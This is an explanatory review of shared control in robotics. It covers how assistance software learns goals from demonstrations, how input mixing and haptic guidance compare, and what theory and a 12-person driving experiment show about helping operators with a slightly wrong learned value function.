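# How assistance with a slightly wrong learned goal affects human operators in shared control

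## Shared control, learned goals and the ways a goal can be slightly wrong

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the same device at the same time. For example, a surgeon moves a cutting tool by hand while a robot resists any movement outside the surgical plan, or a driver turns a steering wheel while a motor also applies force to it. The machine's help always serves a goal, which some systems learn from examples of people doing the task. A learned goal can be close to what the person wants without matching it, and the help is then slightly misdirected.

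The engineers Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where person and computer are active at once, from trading control, where they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) builds on that distinction and adds that either party should be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes warning beeps and cruise control that runs until it returns control to the driver. Many robotics papers call shared control "shared autonomy". *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, uses the two terms interchangeably.

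A person (the operator, from here on) who wants a cup from a table might steer a robot arm toward it with a joystick. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested almost exactly this task, with a canteen, a block and a cup on the table. In a second task, people speared bites of food with a commercial assistive arm. Its joystick controls only two of the hand's six directions of motion at a time, and the operator presses a button to switch between them. People who use such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. Software that turns the hand and lines up the fingers can help, provided it aims at the right thing.

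### How a machine learns what to aim for

To aim at anything, the software needs a way to score situations. Engineers start from a reward, a number attached to each state of the world (here, where the hand and the objects are) or to each action in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A value function scores a state by the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy:

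V(s) = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, starting from state s

R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 when the hand closes on the cup and 0 otherwise. Two steps before the grasp, the value is 0.9², or 0.81. Ten steps before, it is about 0.35. The reward is 0 at both points, so it doesn't indicate which way to move, but the value rises as the hand gets nearer.

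In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), the assistance predicts the next state for each command the machine could give, looks up that state's value, and chooses the command that leads to the highest value. This works if the reward depends only on the state and not on which command is given. Javdani and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so their arm seeks the lowest value. They use a separate value function for each object on the table and weight each one by the probability that the operator wants that object.

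Writing a reward by hand is easy for a cup but hard for many real tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of someone doing a task well and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. Scobee's version, for an on-screen driving task, divides the map into tiles and records which tiles the expert's runs cross. It first looks for tile rewards that make the expert's runs score higher than a random driver's by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those rewards, adds that policy's runs to the comparison set, and looks for new rewards under which the expert's runs score higher than all the runs in the set. After repeating this for a number of rounds, the program has a reward and the corresponding value function.

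A learned reward can be slightly wrong for several reasons. Many different rewards fit the same recordings (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so the program needs extra assumptions to choose among them. Demonstrators are inconsistent, and detail smaller than a tile is blurred. Scobee's assistance also relies on the assumption that a new operator means to behave as the expert did, which may be false. A misspecified goal is a goal, reward or value function that differs from what the operator is trying to do. Assistance is well-aligned when its value function fits the real task and misaligned when the fit is only rough. Scobee compared the two on one driving task.

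### Two ways of helping

Once the software has a preferred command, it can act on the device or on the operator's hand. Input mixing changes the operator's command before it reaches the device. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of how robot arms can show their users what they have inferred, gives linear blending as the typical method. It is a weighted average:

command to the arm = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × machine's command

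The weight α is the assistance share, which runs from 0, where the operator steers alone, to 1, where the machine does. A designer can hold α constant or let it rise with the software's confidence about the target. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps α at 0 until the estimated probability of one goal passes 0.8, and then raises it only to 0.1.

Averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. Scobee gives the example of an obstacle straight ahead, which the operator tries to pass on the right and the machine on the left. Either command alone would avoid the obstacle, but blending them equally (α = 0.5) causes a collision.

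Haptic guidance pushes on the handle or wheel instead of changing the command. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, define it as keeping the handle's position as the direct input to the device. In Scobee's design, the push acts like a damped spring between the handle's position and the position the software would choose, so the force grows with the gap, up to a cap. Because people take a moment to respond, the software has to compute the push for where the device will be shortly. The force felt late when the software used the device's current position. In the cup example, haptic guidance requires a motorized joystick.

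The two methods differ in who has final control. Under haptic guidance the operator can yield to the force, ignore it or resist it, and as long as the motor is weaker than the person, the person decides where the device goes. Under input mixing the machine alters the command after the operator gives it, and Abbink, Carlson and colleagues conclude that the robot has final steering authority. That seems right in principle but too strong for some designs. Fu and colleagues set the assistance share at 0.1, leaving the operator nine-tenths of the weight, so that the operator could always override the arm. Under haptic guidance, on the other hand, a stiff enough spring comes close to full automation. The 2011 paper by Abbink and colleagues says that strong guidance improves performance while person and machine agree, and that weak guidance is easy to overrule but doesn't help much.

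An operator feels a disagreement immediately when the assistance pushes on the handle, but when inputs are mixed, the disagreement stays hidden until the arm drifts, unless the designer adds a signal. Abbink's group builds haptic systems, such as a gas pedal that pushes back, and argues for them partly from its own design principles, so the case for them needs experimental support.

### Four kinds of goal error

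The machine's goal can be wrong in four ways, which cause problems for the operator at different times and to different degrees.

When a target is displaced, the machine identifies the right object but has its position slightly wrong. For example, a badly calibrated camera might place the cup three centimetres to the left of where it stands. For most of the reach, the assistance moves the arm the way the operator wants, but near the cup, where precision matters, it pulls the fingers to one side.

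When the system picks the wrong target, the cup the operator wants is among its candidate objects, but the arm reaches for the block. Many systems infer the target from joystick commands by assigning each object a probability and raising it for the objects that the commands fit. Early in a reach, when the cup and block are in nearly the same direction, the commands fit both. Javdani and colleagues count only the operator's own input as evidence, because if the software also counts the motion it caused itself, it raises the probability of whichever object it already rated most likely. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) notes that people's errors are often systematic, and that standard inference then fails to recover what they want. For example, if an operator habitually steers wide to the left, such software infers that they want whatever stands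 on the left.

A missing target is one that the operator wants but the list doesn't contain, such as a spoon. More evidence doesn't fix this, because in the standard method, as Fu and colleagues describe it, the software compares only the listed goals and their probabilities always add up to one. If the operator's movements fit the cup badly and the block worse, the cup's probability still rises, and the software can assign a high probability to a goal the operator never had. Fu and colleagues add a rule that returns full control to the operator when the operator's command points more than a right angle away from the help for every listed goal. This should work for a spoon at the far end of the table, but it would probably fail for one right beside the cup, because help toward the cup points almost the same way as help toward the spoon.

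Reddy and colleagues drop the list. Their software learns how good each action is in each situation from task rewards, including the operator's verdict on success or failure. Among the actions that score well enough, it then carries out the one closest to the operator's. They avoid always taking the best-scoring action because people steer by watching the effects of their own commands, and software that keeps overriding those commands makes the steering it depends on worse. Dropping the list removes the risk of a missing entry, but any mistake is now in the learned scores.

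The remaining error is reaching the right object in a way the operator doesn't want. The arm may approach the right cup too fast, or from above when the operator meant to come in from the side. Javdani and colleagues saw this in their grasping test, in which ten people, all with robotics experience, used two kinds of help. One started at once by moving toward all likely objects, and the other waited until it was confident of a single object. Participants finished faster and moved the joystick less with the help that started at once, but felt less in control. Some of those who disliked it were pushing against the arm. From the recordings, Javdani and colleagues worked out what the arm would have done had it known the true target, and found that at least one person's input at times opposed that help too. Their cost function counted only distance to the target pose, so it didn't account for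 how a person likes to get there. One participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

Noise from a trembling hand or a jittery sensor disturbs the command in both directions, so much of it cancels over a whole reach. A misspecified goal instead produces the same pull every time the arm is in the same place, so waiting doesn't help and the operator has to counter the pull or learn to tolerate it.

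Failure to act is different too. In the feeding task of Javdani and colleagues, the method that waited for confidence helped for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to begin. While such a system is idle, it misses a chance to help, but the operator is roughly where they would have been with a plain joystick. Fu and colleagues deliberately use a rule that hands back control when the target is missing, on the view that no help is better than help toward the wrong thing.

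### What "better off" means

That view is much less obviously right for small errors. Help aimed three centimetres away from a cup saves the person work over most of the reach but adds some at the end. When is roughly right help better for a person than no help, and when is it worse?

Researchers were slow to test this. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues concede that their field, including themselves, mostly evaluated systems on the tasks the systems were designed for, an approach they call "rather self-confirming". Samples are also small. In Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with more than two was 10.

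The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Task performance includes measures such as whether the hand got the cup, how long it took and how far it strayed from the path. Control effort is how much the operator has to move or push. Javdani and colleagues measure it by adding up the joystick's movement, and Scobee by adding up the angle the handle turns. Many studies also ask people how hard the work felt, most often with NASA's workload questionnaire, the TLX.

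High user effort doesn't prove that the learned goal is wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm that has correctly inferred that its user wants a tissue, but the user can't tell that it has and keeps steering unnecessarily.

Sense of control is the operator's reported feeling of being in charge of the device, usually measured by rating a statement such as "I felt in control" from 1 to 7. Trust is harder to assess because more of it is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the machine's actual performance. An operator who relaxes their grip just as the assistance starts pulling toward a displaced target trusts it too much. Trust also takes time to form, and the 2011 review by Abbink and colleagues found little evidence about trust or overreliance in long-term use of haptic guidance, though it found ample evidence that the guidance improves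 performance and reduces effort in the short term.

Assistance can improve some of these outcomes while worsening others. *Assistron* (2026) tested a system that combines a person's joystick commands with a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. People rated the assisted arm quicker and easier to use than one controlled by joystick alone, and reported less mental and physical effort. They rated it lower on trust and on doing what they wanted, but higher on whether they would use it again.

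## What mathematical analysis predicts

Estimating how much a slightly wrong goal harms an operator requires a measure of how wrong the goal is. One candidate is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Another is the loss in behaviour, which is how much worse the machine does, by the person's own reward, because it acts on what it learned. Distance is easier to compute, but it can predict the loss poorly.

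### Distance between rewards and loss in behaviour

In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed how robotics researchers score learned rewards. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features of the robot's path, such as its length and jerkiness, and the robot learns the weights. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which equals 1 when both give the features the same relative importance. Reward-based measures take the robot's best path under the learned weights and score it with the true weights. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score.

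In one example, a robot drives along smooth curves for a user who cares equally about a short path and a gentle one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on gentleness, and the other reverses these weights. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights. On one route, where the best possible score is −5.84, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second a regret of 0.52. When the robot has to reach a different destination, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

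A small change in the learned weights can abruptly change the path a planner chooses. Many different weights produce the same tight detour around an obstacle, until a slightly higher weight on path length switches the path to the other side. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret has no upper limit, however close the cosine between the learned and true weights is to 1, unless it is exactly 1. They also prove that a high score on one training task guarantees nothing about the next task.

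These are worst cases, so the researchers also simulated a car-like robot, a highway driver and a drink-serving arm, with 100 random sets of weights for each. The correlation between the cosine and the reward collected averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 for individual users and tasks. Scores on a training task predicted scores on other tasks well for the serving arm (an average correlation of 0.80) and weakly for the other two. All the users were simulated and the planning problems were simple, so the results don't show how large the problem is on real robots.

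In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a better way to measure the distance between two rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values greatly without changing which behaviour is better. Flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely changes the values but reverses every preference. Another harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. In effect, it rewards the arm for approaching the cup and penalises it for backing away. Their method removes such harmless differences and rescales both rewards to the same size before measuring the distance. They prove that the worst-case regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, one version of the measure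 had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for an older measure called EPIC.

That guarantee applies to one environment at a time, so it is consistent with the finding that a good score on one task may not carry over to the next. In shared control, a learned goal can therefore be called "roughly aligned" only for a particular task, since a goal that is harmless on one route may be harmful on another. All these measures except the crudest comparisons of predictions require the true reward, which researchers have for simulated users but not for real ones.

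### How much a wrong value function can cost

Computer scientists say that a machine acts greedily if, like Scobee's assistance, it always heads for the next state with the highest value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked how badly a greedy machine can do when its value function is off by at most ε in every state. Compared with the best policy, it loses at most

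2γε / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, whatever state it starts from.

The proof starts from the state where the loss, L, is greatest. There, the learned value of the next state can be up to ε too low for the right move and up to ε too high for a wrong one. Both errors are discounted by γ because they concern the next state, so one wrong choice loses at most 2γε. The machine is then in a new state, where it can lose at most L, also discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

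With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, a single choice can lose up to 1.9, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.05 gives a total loss of up to 38. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, even a perfect run is worth at most 20, so a loss of 38 is impossible. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.53. If the machine's reward estimate for each action is also off by up to 0.1, the bound rises by 4.

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the bound as quite likely loose, and for many errors it is extremely loose. A greedy machine uses only the ranking of the states it can reach next. If the learned function is too high by 5 everywhere, the machine still acts optimally because the ranking is unchanged, yet for γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of up to 90.

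A much smaller error can stop the hand from reaching the cup if it occurs where neighbouring values are close. In the cup example, with γ = 0.9, the true value is 0.349 ten steps from the cup and 0.387 nine steps from it. If the learned function is 0.02 too high at ten steps and 0.02 too low at nine, staying put looks better than moving closer, so a hand that starts ten steps away never moves and loses the full 0.349. The bound for that error is 0.36, only slightly more than the actual loss. One step from the cup, neighbouring values differ by about 0.09, so errors of 0.02 would not change what the hand does.

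Singh and Yee warn that in a task with a single goal, a tiny discounted loss can be a complete failure. A cup fifty steps away is worth only 0.005 at γ = 0.9, so help that never reaches it loses only that much. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis to tasks judged by their worst outcome instead of their average, which seems a better fit for surgery.

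The bound applies to a machine that makes every choice itself, which in a blended system means an assistance share of 1. An operator who is also steering can correct a wrong move before the losses accumulate, but the bound does not measure how much correcting they have to do.

### A displaced target in one dimension

A deliberately simple case gives a feel for the sizes involved. It is an illustration and nobody fitted it to data. A device slides along a line. The operator wants it at 0, and the machine has learned a goal δ millimetres to the right. Each commands a speed in proportion to the distance left to its own goal, with the same gain k. When the device is at position x, the blended command is

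(1 − α)(−kx) + α(−k(x − δ)) = −k(x − αδ)

The command is zero at x = αδ, so the device settles there. To bring it to 0, the operator has to aim at some other point h, chosen so that (1 − α)h + αδ = 0. This gives h = −αδ / (1 − α). For a goal that is 10 mm off:

| Assistance share α | Where the device settles if the operator aims at the target | Where the operator must aim to hit the target |
|---|---|---|
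| 0.1 | 1 mm | −1.1 mm |
| 0.5 | 5 mm | −10 mm |
| 0.9 | 9 mm | −90 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | impossible |

Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the uncorrected error less than doubles, while the correction needed to cancel it grows ninefold. A study that records only where the device ends up could therefore miss most of the effect on an operator who is compensating. Real joysticks have a limited range, so the correction becomes impossible before α reaches 1. Steering more sharply reduces the error a little. At α = 0.5, an operator with twice the machine's gain ends up 3.3 mm off instead of 5 mm.

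The same illustration gives one answer to when roughly right help is better than none. Suppose that the operator's own aim misses by a random amount from one attempt to the next, with a typical size of σ (the standard deviation), while the machine is always wrong by δ. The average squared error of the blend is

(1 − α)²σ² + α²δ²

In a simple model of shared control, the output is a weighted average of the person's aim and the machine's, with the machine's share written as α. The person's aim varies randomly around the true goal with standard deviation σ, and the machine always aims a distance δ away from it. The expected squared error is (1 − α)²σ² + α²δ², compared with σ² without help. At α = 0.5, help improves accuracy if δ is less than about 1.7σ. At α = 0.9, δ must be less than about 1.1σ. The most accurate share is σ² / (σ² + δ²). If the machine is 10 mm off, that share is 0.5 for someone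 whose hand typically misses by 10 mm and 0.04 for someone who typically misses by 2 mm. The same flawed help can therefore benefit a person with a tremor and harm the accuracy of someone with a steady hand. A small enough share always improves accuracy in this model, but the model ignores how the help feels.

A designer can't use that formula directly because δ isn't available to the software, so many systems base the assistance share on the software's confidence instead. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), the share depends on the gap in probability between the most likely goal and the runner-up. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, support this approach with a theorem that the best share decreases with uncertainty about the goal and increases as the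 surroundings become more constrained. The second result is close to one of their assumptions, that help becomes more valuable as constraints tighten. The first treats the software's probabilities as correct. If the camera misplaces the cup by 10 mm, the software can assign the cup a probability of 1 and still aim 10 mm off. The rule then recommends a large share in the tight spaces where that error matters most.

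Under haptic guidance, the sum looks similar. Let the guidance act as a spring of stiffness kg that pulls the handle toward δ, and the operator's arm as a spring of stiffness kh that pulls it toward 0. The forces balance where kg(δ − x) = kh·x, so the handle rests at

x = δ·kg / (kg + kh)

If the guidance and the operator's arm are equally stiff, the handle rests at 0.5δ, and if the guidance is nine times as stiff as the arm, it rests at 0.9δ. The fraction kg / (kg + kh) has the same role as α, but the operator can change it by tensing the arm, which raises kh. Doubling kh from equal stiffness reduces the error from a half of δ to a third. Holding the handle exactly at 0 takes a steady force of kg·δ. For a guidance stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre and a 10 mm error, this force is 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. Under input mixing with a share of 1, the operator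 cannot correct the error with any amount of effort.

Neither formula lets the machine react to the correction. If each side keeps increasing its command until its own error is gone, the blended device stays at αδ while the commands grow in opposite directions without limit. Driving researchers have used game theory to model such conflicts. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* compares two models of a driver facing automated steering. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's steering is the best reply to the other's. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first and the other responds. Both models assume the driver can predict what the controller will do.

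### Why two good commands can make a bad one

Averaging the operator's and the machine's goals gives a compromise when nothing lies between them, as in the cases so far. It can cause a collision when there is an obstacle that one would pass on the left and the other on the right, as in Scobee's example. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) models the operator's intention and the machine's plan as probability distributions over paths, and looks for the path with the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement between the two. If each distribution has a single peak, that path is exactly a weighted average. If either has several peaks, such as one for each way round an obstacle, the paper proves that averaging is not optimal in general, however agreement is defined.

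Suppose the obstacle is a metre wide, and the operator plans to pass 80 cm to the right of its centre and the machine 80 cm to the left. The blended path hits the obstacle whenever the machine's share of control is between 0.19 and 0.81. Below that range the operator gets little help, and above it the machine overrides a safe choice. Trautman proposes that the machine also keep its second-best plan as an option. If that plan also passes on the right, the joint calculation picks it, because the gain in agreement outweighs the small loss in efficiency.

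In this example, neither the human nor the machine has the wrong goal. But Trautman's argument, combined with Wilde and Alonso-Mora's observation about planners, makes small goal errors more worrying. A slight error in the learned weights can flip the machine's preferred side, and blending can then cause a crash.

Trautman also objects to systems that infer the operator's goal, plan toward it and then average the plan with the operator's command, because they count the operator's input twice. This criticism is fair statistically, but it is less convincing when the inferred goal is wrong, because the operator can still use the raw command to pull away. He ran no experiments, and his alternative depends on a good model of the paths the operator might want.

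Another way to avoid bad averages is to let only one side steer at a time. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculates when a person should try to take over from the machine. Taking over requires attention, which the model counts as a penalty, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. An attempt is worthwhile when p times the future benefit of human control is at least as large as the penalty. If the penalty is 1, the benefit must be at least 2 when p is 0.5, and at least 10 when p is 0.1. Under this rule, a slightly wrong goal can go uncorrected indefinitely because no single takeover meets the threshold. However, the model gives the person and machine the same objective, so it doesn't cover misspecified goals. An earlier paper, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), allows objectives that differ somewhat.

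### Steering through the software's guess

In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) examine what it is like to operate a system that infers the goal from joystick commands. They make no assumptions about the operator. They analyse the assistance as a machine with its own dynamics, as an engineer would analyse an aircraft that a pilot has to fly. Their example is a version of Javdani and colleagues' method in which the operator's commands affect the robot only through the estimate of the goal.

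Apart from the rescaling that keeps the total at one, the software's update of each goal's probability is a running sum of logarithms:

new log-probability = old log-probability + evidence from the latest command

Old readings keep their full weight in this sum. If each reading fits the cup twice as well as the block, the odds for the cup are about 1,000 to 1 after ten readings and about a million to 1 after twenty. An operator who then decides to pick up the block needs twenty equally clear readings in the other direction to get back to even odds, and until then the arm keeps favouring the cup. The longer someone has pursued one goal, the longer the delay when they change their mind. The same sum also makes the software increasingly certain of a wrong goal when the right one is missing from its list.

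Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old log-probability by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old evidence fades. With a factor of 0.9, the odds in this example never exceed about 1,000 to 1, and a change of goal takes about seven readings to register, however long the operator had been steering toward the cup. They didn't test this method on users. It also makes the software less certain when it is right, so a system that waits for near-certainty before it helps might wait longer.

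Aronson and Short also worked out where the operator can make the robot go. In open space, with assistance that simply moves toward the goals, the robot's hand heads for an average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. This average always lies inside the convex hull of the goals, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. For a cup, a block and a canteen on a table, the hull is a triangle. When the hand is outside the triangle, the assistance moves it toward the triangle whatever the operator does. Inside, the operator can bring the hand to any point, but only by adjusting the probabilities until the weighted average falls there. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that it may explain why people dislike assistance that improves their results.

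Whether the operator can correct for a displaced target therefore depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the recorded cup is at 0 and the block, the only other goal, is 400 mm to its right. If the real cup is 30 mm to the right of its recorded position, the operator can reach it by keeping the block's probability at 7.5%, which nobody would do deliberately but a person might find by trial and error. If the real cup is 30 mm to the left, it lies outside the hull and no input will get the hand there. Mixing some of the operator's own command back in lets the hand move outside the hull, but the operator must then supply the steady correction worked out above.

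### When second-guessing an operator pays

All the analyses above treat what the operator wants as settled and examine how the machine interferes with it. But people also make mistakes, and correcting them is one reason to have assistance. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and then does what seems best. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to order an action the better it is, so they make small mistakes much more often than serious ones.

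If the robot's model of the person is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never does worse in expectation than one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the person never makes a mistake. Any single order may be a mistake, but mistakes average out over many orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, though this takes longer because each order is weaker evidence. The gain comes entirely from disobeying, and as the robot learns, it follows fewer orders until it carries out only the best ones.

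Milli and colleagues then simulated a robot with ten possible actions and a wrong model, which lacked some of the features that mattered to the person. This robot could do worse than an obedient one, and it obeyed less often than it would have with the right model. For example, an operator might keep steering a robot arm around a glass of water while the assistance software models only distance and speed. The software cannot represent the operator's concern for the glass, so it would treat each detour as a mistake and straighten the path.

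A robot's model can even make an order impossible to follow, because the robot will only carry out an action that is best under some set of weights it can represent. In an example adapted from the paper, if the model only allows that faster is always better or always worse, the robot will choose full speed or the slowest speed and never follow an order for medium speed, however often the person repeats it.

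Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. After enough orders the robot learns that they don't matter, and until then it obeys more often than it would with the right model. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. If a robot picks the weights under which the orders are most probable, misjudging how error-prone the person is does no harm, because the mistake scales all the weights by the same factor and does not change how the robot ranks actions. The same mistake can change the behavior of the robot that is optimal when its model is right.

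They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that picks the most probable weights from a single order should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of weights usually makes it look best. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and counts how often it would have agreed. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test only catches orders that the model can't fit. A target recorded 10 mm from its true position would probably pass, because commands toward the true position fit the recorded one nearly as well.

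### What the models assume about the operator

Most of these results depend on a simple model of the operator. Wilde and Alonso-Mora represent each user as a list of weights. The operator in the one-dimensional illustration always steers in proportion to distance, and the one in Milli and colleagues' model has fixed preferences and makes random mistakes. These models don't capture habitual errors, such as always steering wide to one side. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't really noisily rational, and that standard methods for inferring preferences also assume the person acts as if the robot weren't there. In their model, each step is also independent of the last, whereas a misdirected push on a robot arm changes where the arm is when the next command comes.

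People change their behavior in response to assistance. Aronson and Short chose their approach for that reason, and it is the most cautious of those described here. It shows what an operator could make the system do, but it does not predict what the operator will do.

The equations mostly leave out effort and barely include trust or the sense of control. Banik and Hovakimyan include a cost of taking over and a probability that the person does so, which they say depends partly on trust, but they leave measuring it in real operators to later work. The correction −αδ / (1 − α) assumes an operator who has noticed the pull, judged its size and is willing to keep steering off-target throughout the task. A tired or trusting operator might accept an error of αδ instead.

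## An experiment with well-aligned and misaligned learned value functions

An experiment is needed to find out what operators do, because the models show only what correction they would have to make. In *Haptic Assistance via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2018) had 12 people drive the same roads with help from a well-aligned value function and from a misaligned one. The same learning program produced both functions, so the misaligned one had the kind of error that learning can produce. Scobee's dissertation describes the experiment in full.

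In the task, the operator must steer a vehicle from the bottom of an on-screen map to the top without leaving the road. The vehicle moves at constant speed, and the operator controls only its heading, by rotating the handle of a Phantom Premium, a desktop device whose motors can push back. An arrow on the screen shows where the handle points.

### From an expert's drives to a push on the handle

One of the researchers was the expert and drove each road while the computer recorded the runs. On the program's grid of tiles, a driver can move only up, down, left or right, and the reward depends only on the tile.

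The program uses the expert's runs to find the tile rewards that put the expert ahead of other drivers by the widest margin. Scaling up all the rewards would widen any margin, so the program caps the sum of their squares at 1. It also requires a wider margin over drivers whose paths differ more from the expert's.

The program then computes each tile's value by value iteration. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces the value of each tile with

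V(tile) = R(tile) + γ × (highest V among the tiles one move away)

until the values settle. Off-road tiles and goal tiles are traps. A simulated driver who enters one never leaves and collects its reward at every later step. With γ = 0.9, for example, an off-road tile with a reward of −0.1 has a value of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. A slightly bad reward can therefore produce a steep drop in value at the edge of the road.

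The real vehicle moves continuously, so the software assigns each value to the centre of its tile and interpolates between centres. For example, the value is 0.5 a quarter of the way from a centre with a value of 0.4 to one with a value of 0.8.

During a drive, the software considers only headings within 22.5° of the one the handle points to, and picks the heading that leads to the highest value. Scobee introduced this limit for haptic guidance because a motor of limited strength can't turn someone's hand to a distant heading in time. Input mixing doesn't need the limit, but Scobee applied it there too to make the two methods comparable.

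Under haptic guidance, the motor turns the handle with a torque of

−K × (handle's heading − chosen heading) − B × (change in the handle's heading since the last step)

up to a cap. K is the stiffness of the spring, and B sets the damping, which resists sudden movements. The software looks a moment ahead, as described earlier, on the assumption that the handle stays where it is.

Under input mixing, the operator feels no push and the software doesn't look ahead. The assistance share is 1, so the vehicle takes the heading that the software chose. The operator still has some influence, because turning the handle moves the range of headings from which the software can choose. In the simple blend analysed earlier, a share of 1 left the operator with no influence.

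### How the two value functions differed

The operator has to turn their wrist about 45° on the easy road and about 90° on the hard road, which is close to as far as a wrist can comfortably turn.

To make a misaligned value function for each road, the researchers widened the road in places, recorded the expert driving the wider version, and ran the same learning program on those drives. Participants then drove the original road with help from this function, which could give high values to ground outside the road. The destination was still correct, and most of the help was presumably still correct on stretches the researchers hadn't widened. Of the four kinds of goal error, this is closest to reaching the right object in a way the operator doesn't want.

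The 12 participants were graduate students in Scobee's department, five women and seven men, aged 20 to 28. Some knew robotics, but none knew the project or had experience with haptic devices. Each person drove in four scenarios, which combined the easy or hard road with the well-aligned or misaligned function. In each scenario they made three drives with input mixing and three with haptic guidance, for a total of 24 drives. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and methods between participants so that practice wouldn't favour any scenario or method.

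The experiment measured safety by counting the off-road states the vehicle entered, and control effort by adding up how far the handle turned. After each scenario, participants rated on seven-point scales how much in control they felt and how natural and helpful the assistance was. They also said which of the two methods they preferred.

### Results

Scobee expected input mixing to work better with the well-aligned function and haptic guidance to work better with the misaligned one, and the off-road counts matched this. The value function strongly affected which method kept the vehicle on the road better (F(1,11) = 64.57, p < 0.001). F compares the size of an effect with how much it varies from person to person, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

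The effort results had a similar pattern. The difference in handle rotation between the two methods depended on the value function (F(1,11) = 16.79, p < 0.01) and the road (F(1,11) = 35.93, p < 0.001). How much a misaligned function worsened off-road counts also differed between the roads (F(1,11) = 9.21, p < 0.05). The difference in sense of control between the methods again depended on the value function (F(1,11) = 10.63, p < 0.01).

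Scobee then compared the two methods within each scenario:

| Road and value function | Handle rotation | Off-road states | Sense of control | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, well-aligned | Less with input mixing (p < 0.001) | No significant difference reported | No significant difference (p = 0.37) | None (p = 0.3) |
| Hard, well-aligned | No significant difference reported | Fewer with input mixing (p < 0.05) | Stronger with haptic guidance (p < 0.05) | None (p = 0.48) |
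| Easy, misaligned | No significant difference reported | Fewer with haptic guidance (p < 0.05) | Stronger with haptic guidance (p < 0.05) | Leaning to haptic guidance (p = 0.068) |
| Hard, misaligned | Less with haptic guidance (p < 0.01) | Fewer with haptic guidance (p < 0.01) | Stronger with haptic guidance (p < 0.001) | Haptic guidance (p < 0.001) |

Input mixing kept the vehicle on the hard road better than haptic guidance did when the value function was well aligned, but it did worse on both roads when the function was misaligned. Misalignment therefore reduced performance more under input mixing. Its effect under haptic guidance is less clear, because Scobee doesn't report a test comparing the two value functions within a single method.

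The table has 16 comparisons, and Scobee describes no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, about one in twenty such tests would give a p-value below 0.05. The entries at that level are therefore weak evidence individually, although the very strong overall effect on off-road counts supports the pattern they form. The entries below 0.001 are much stronger evidence. With 12 people, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Scobee used can give a p-value that low only if nearly everyone differs in the same direction. So on the hard road with the wrong value function, almost all participants preferred haptic guidance and felt more in control with it.

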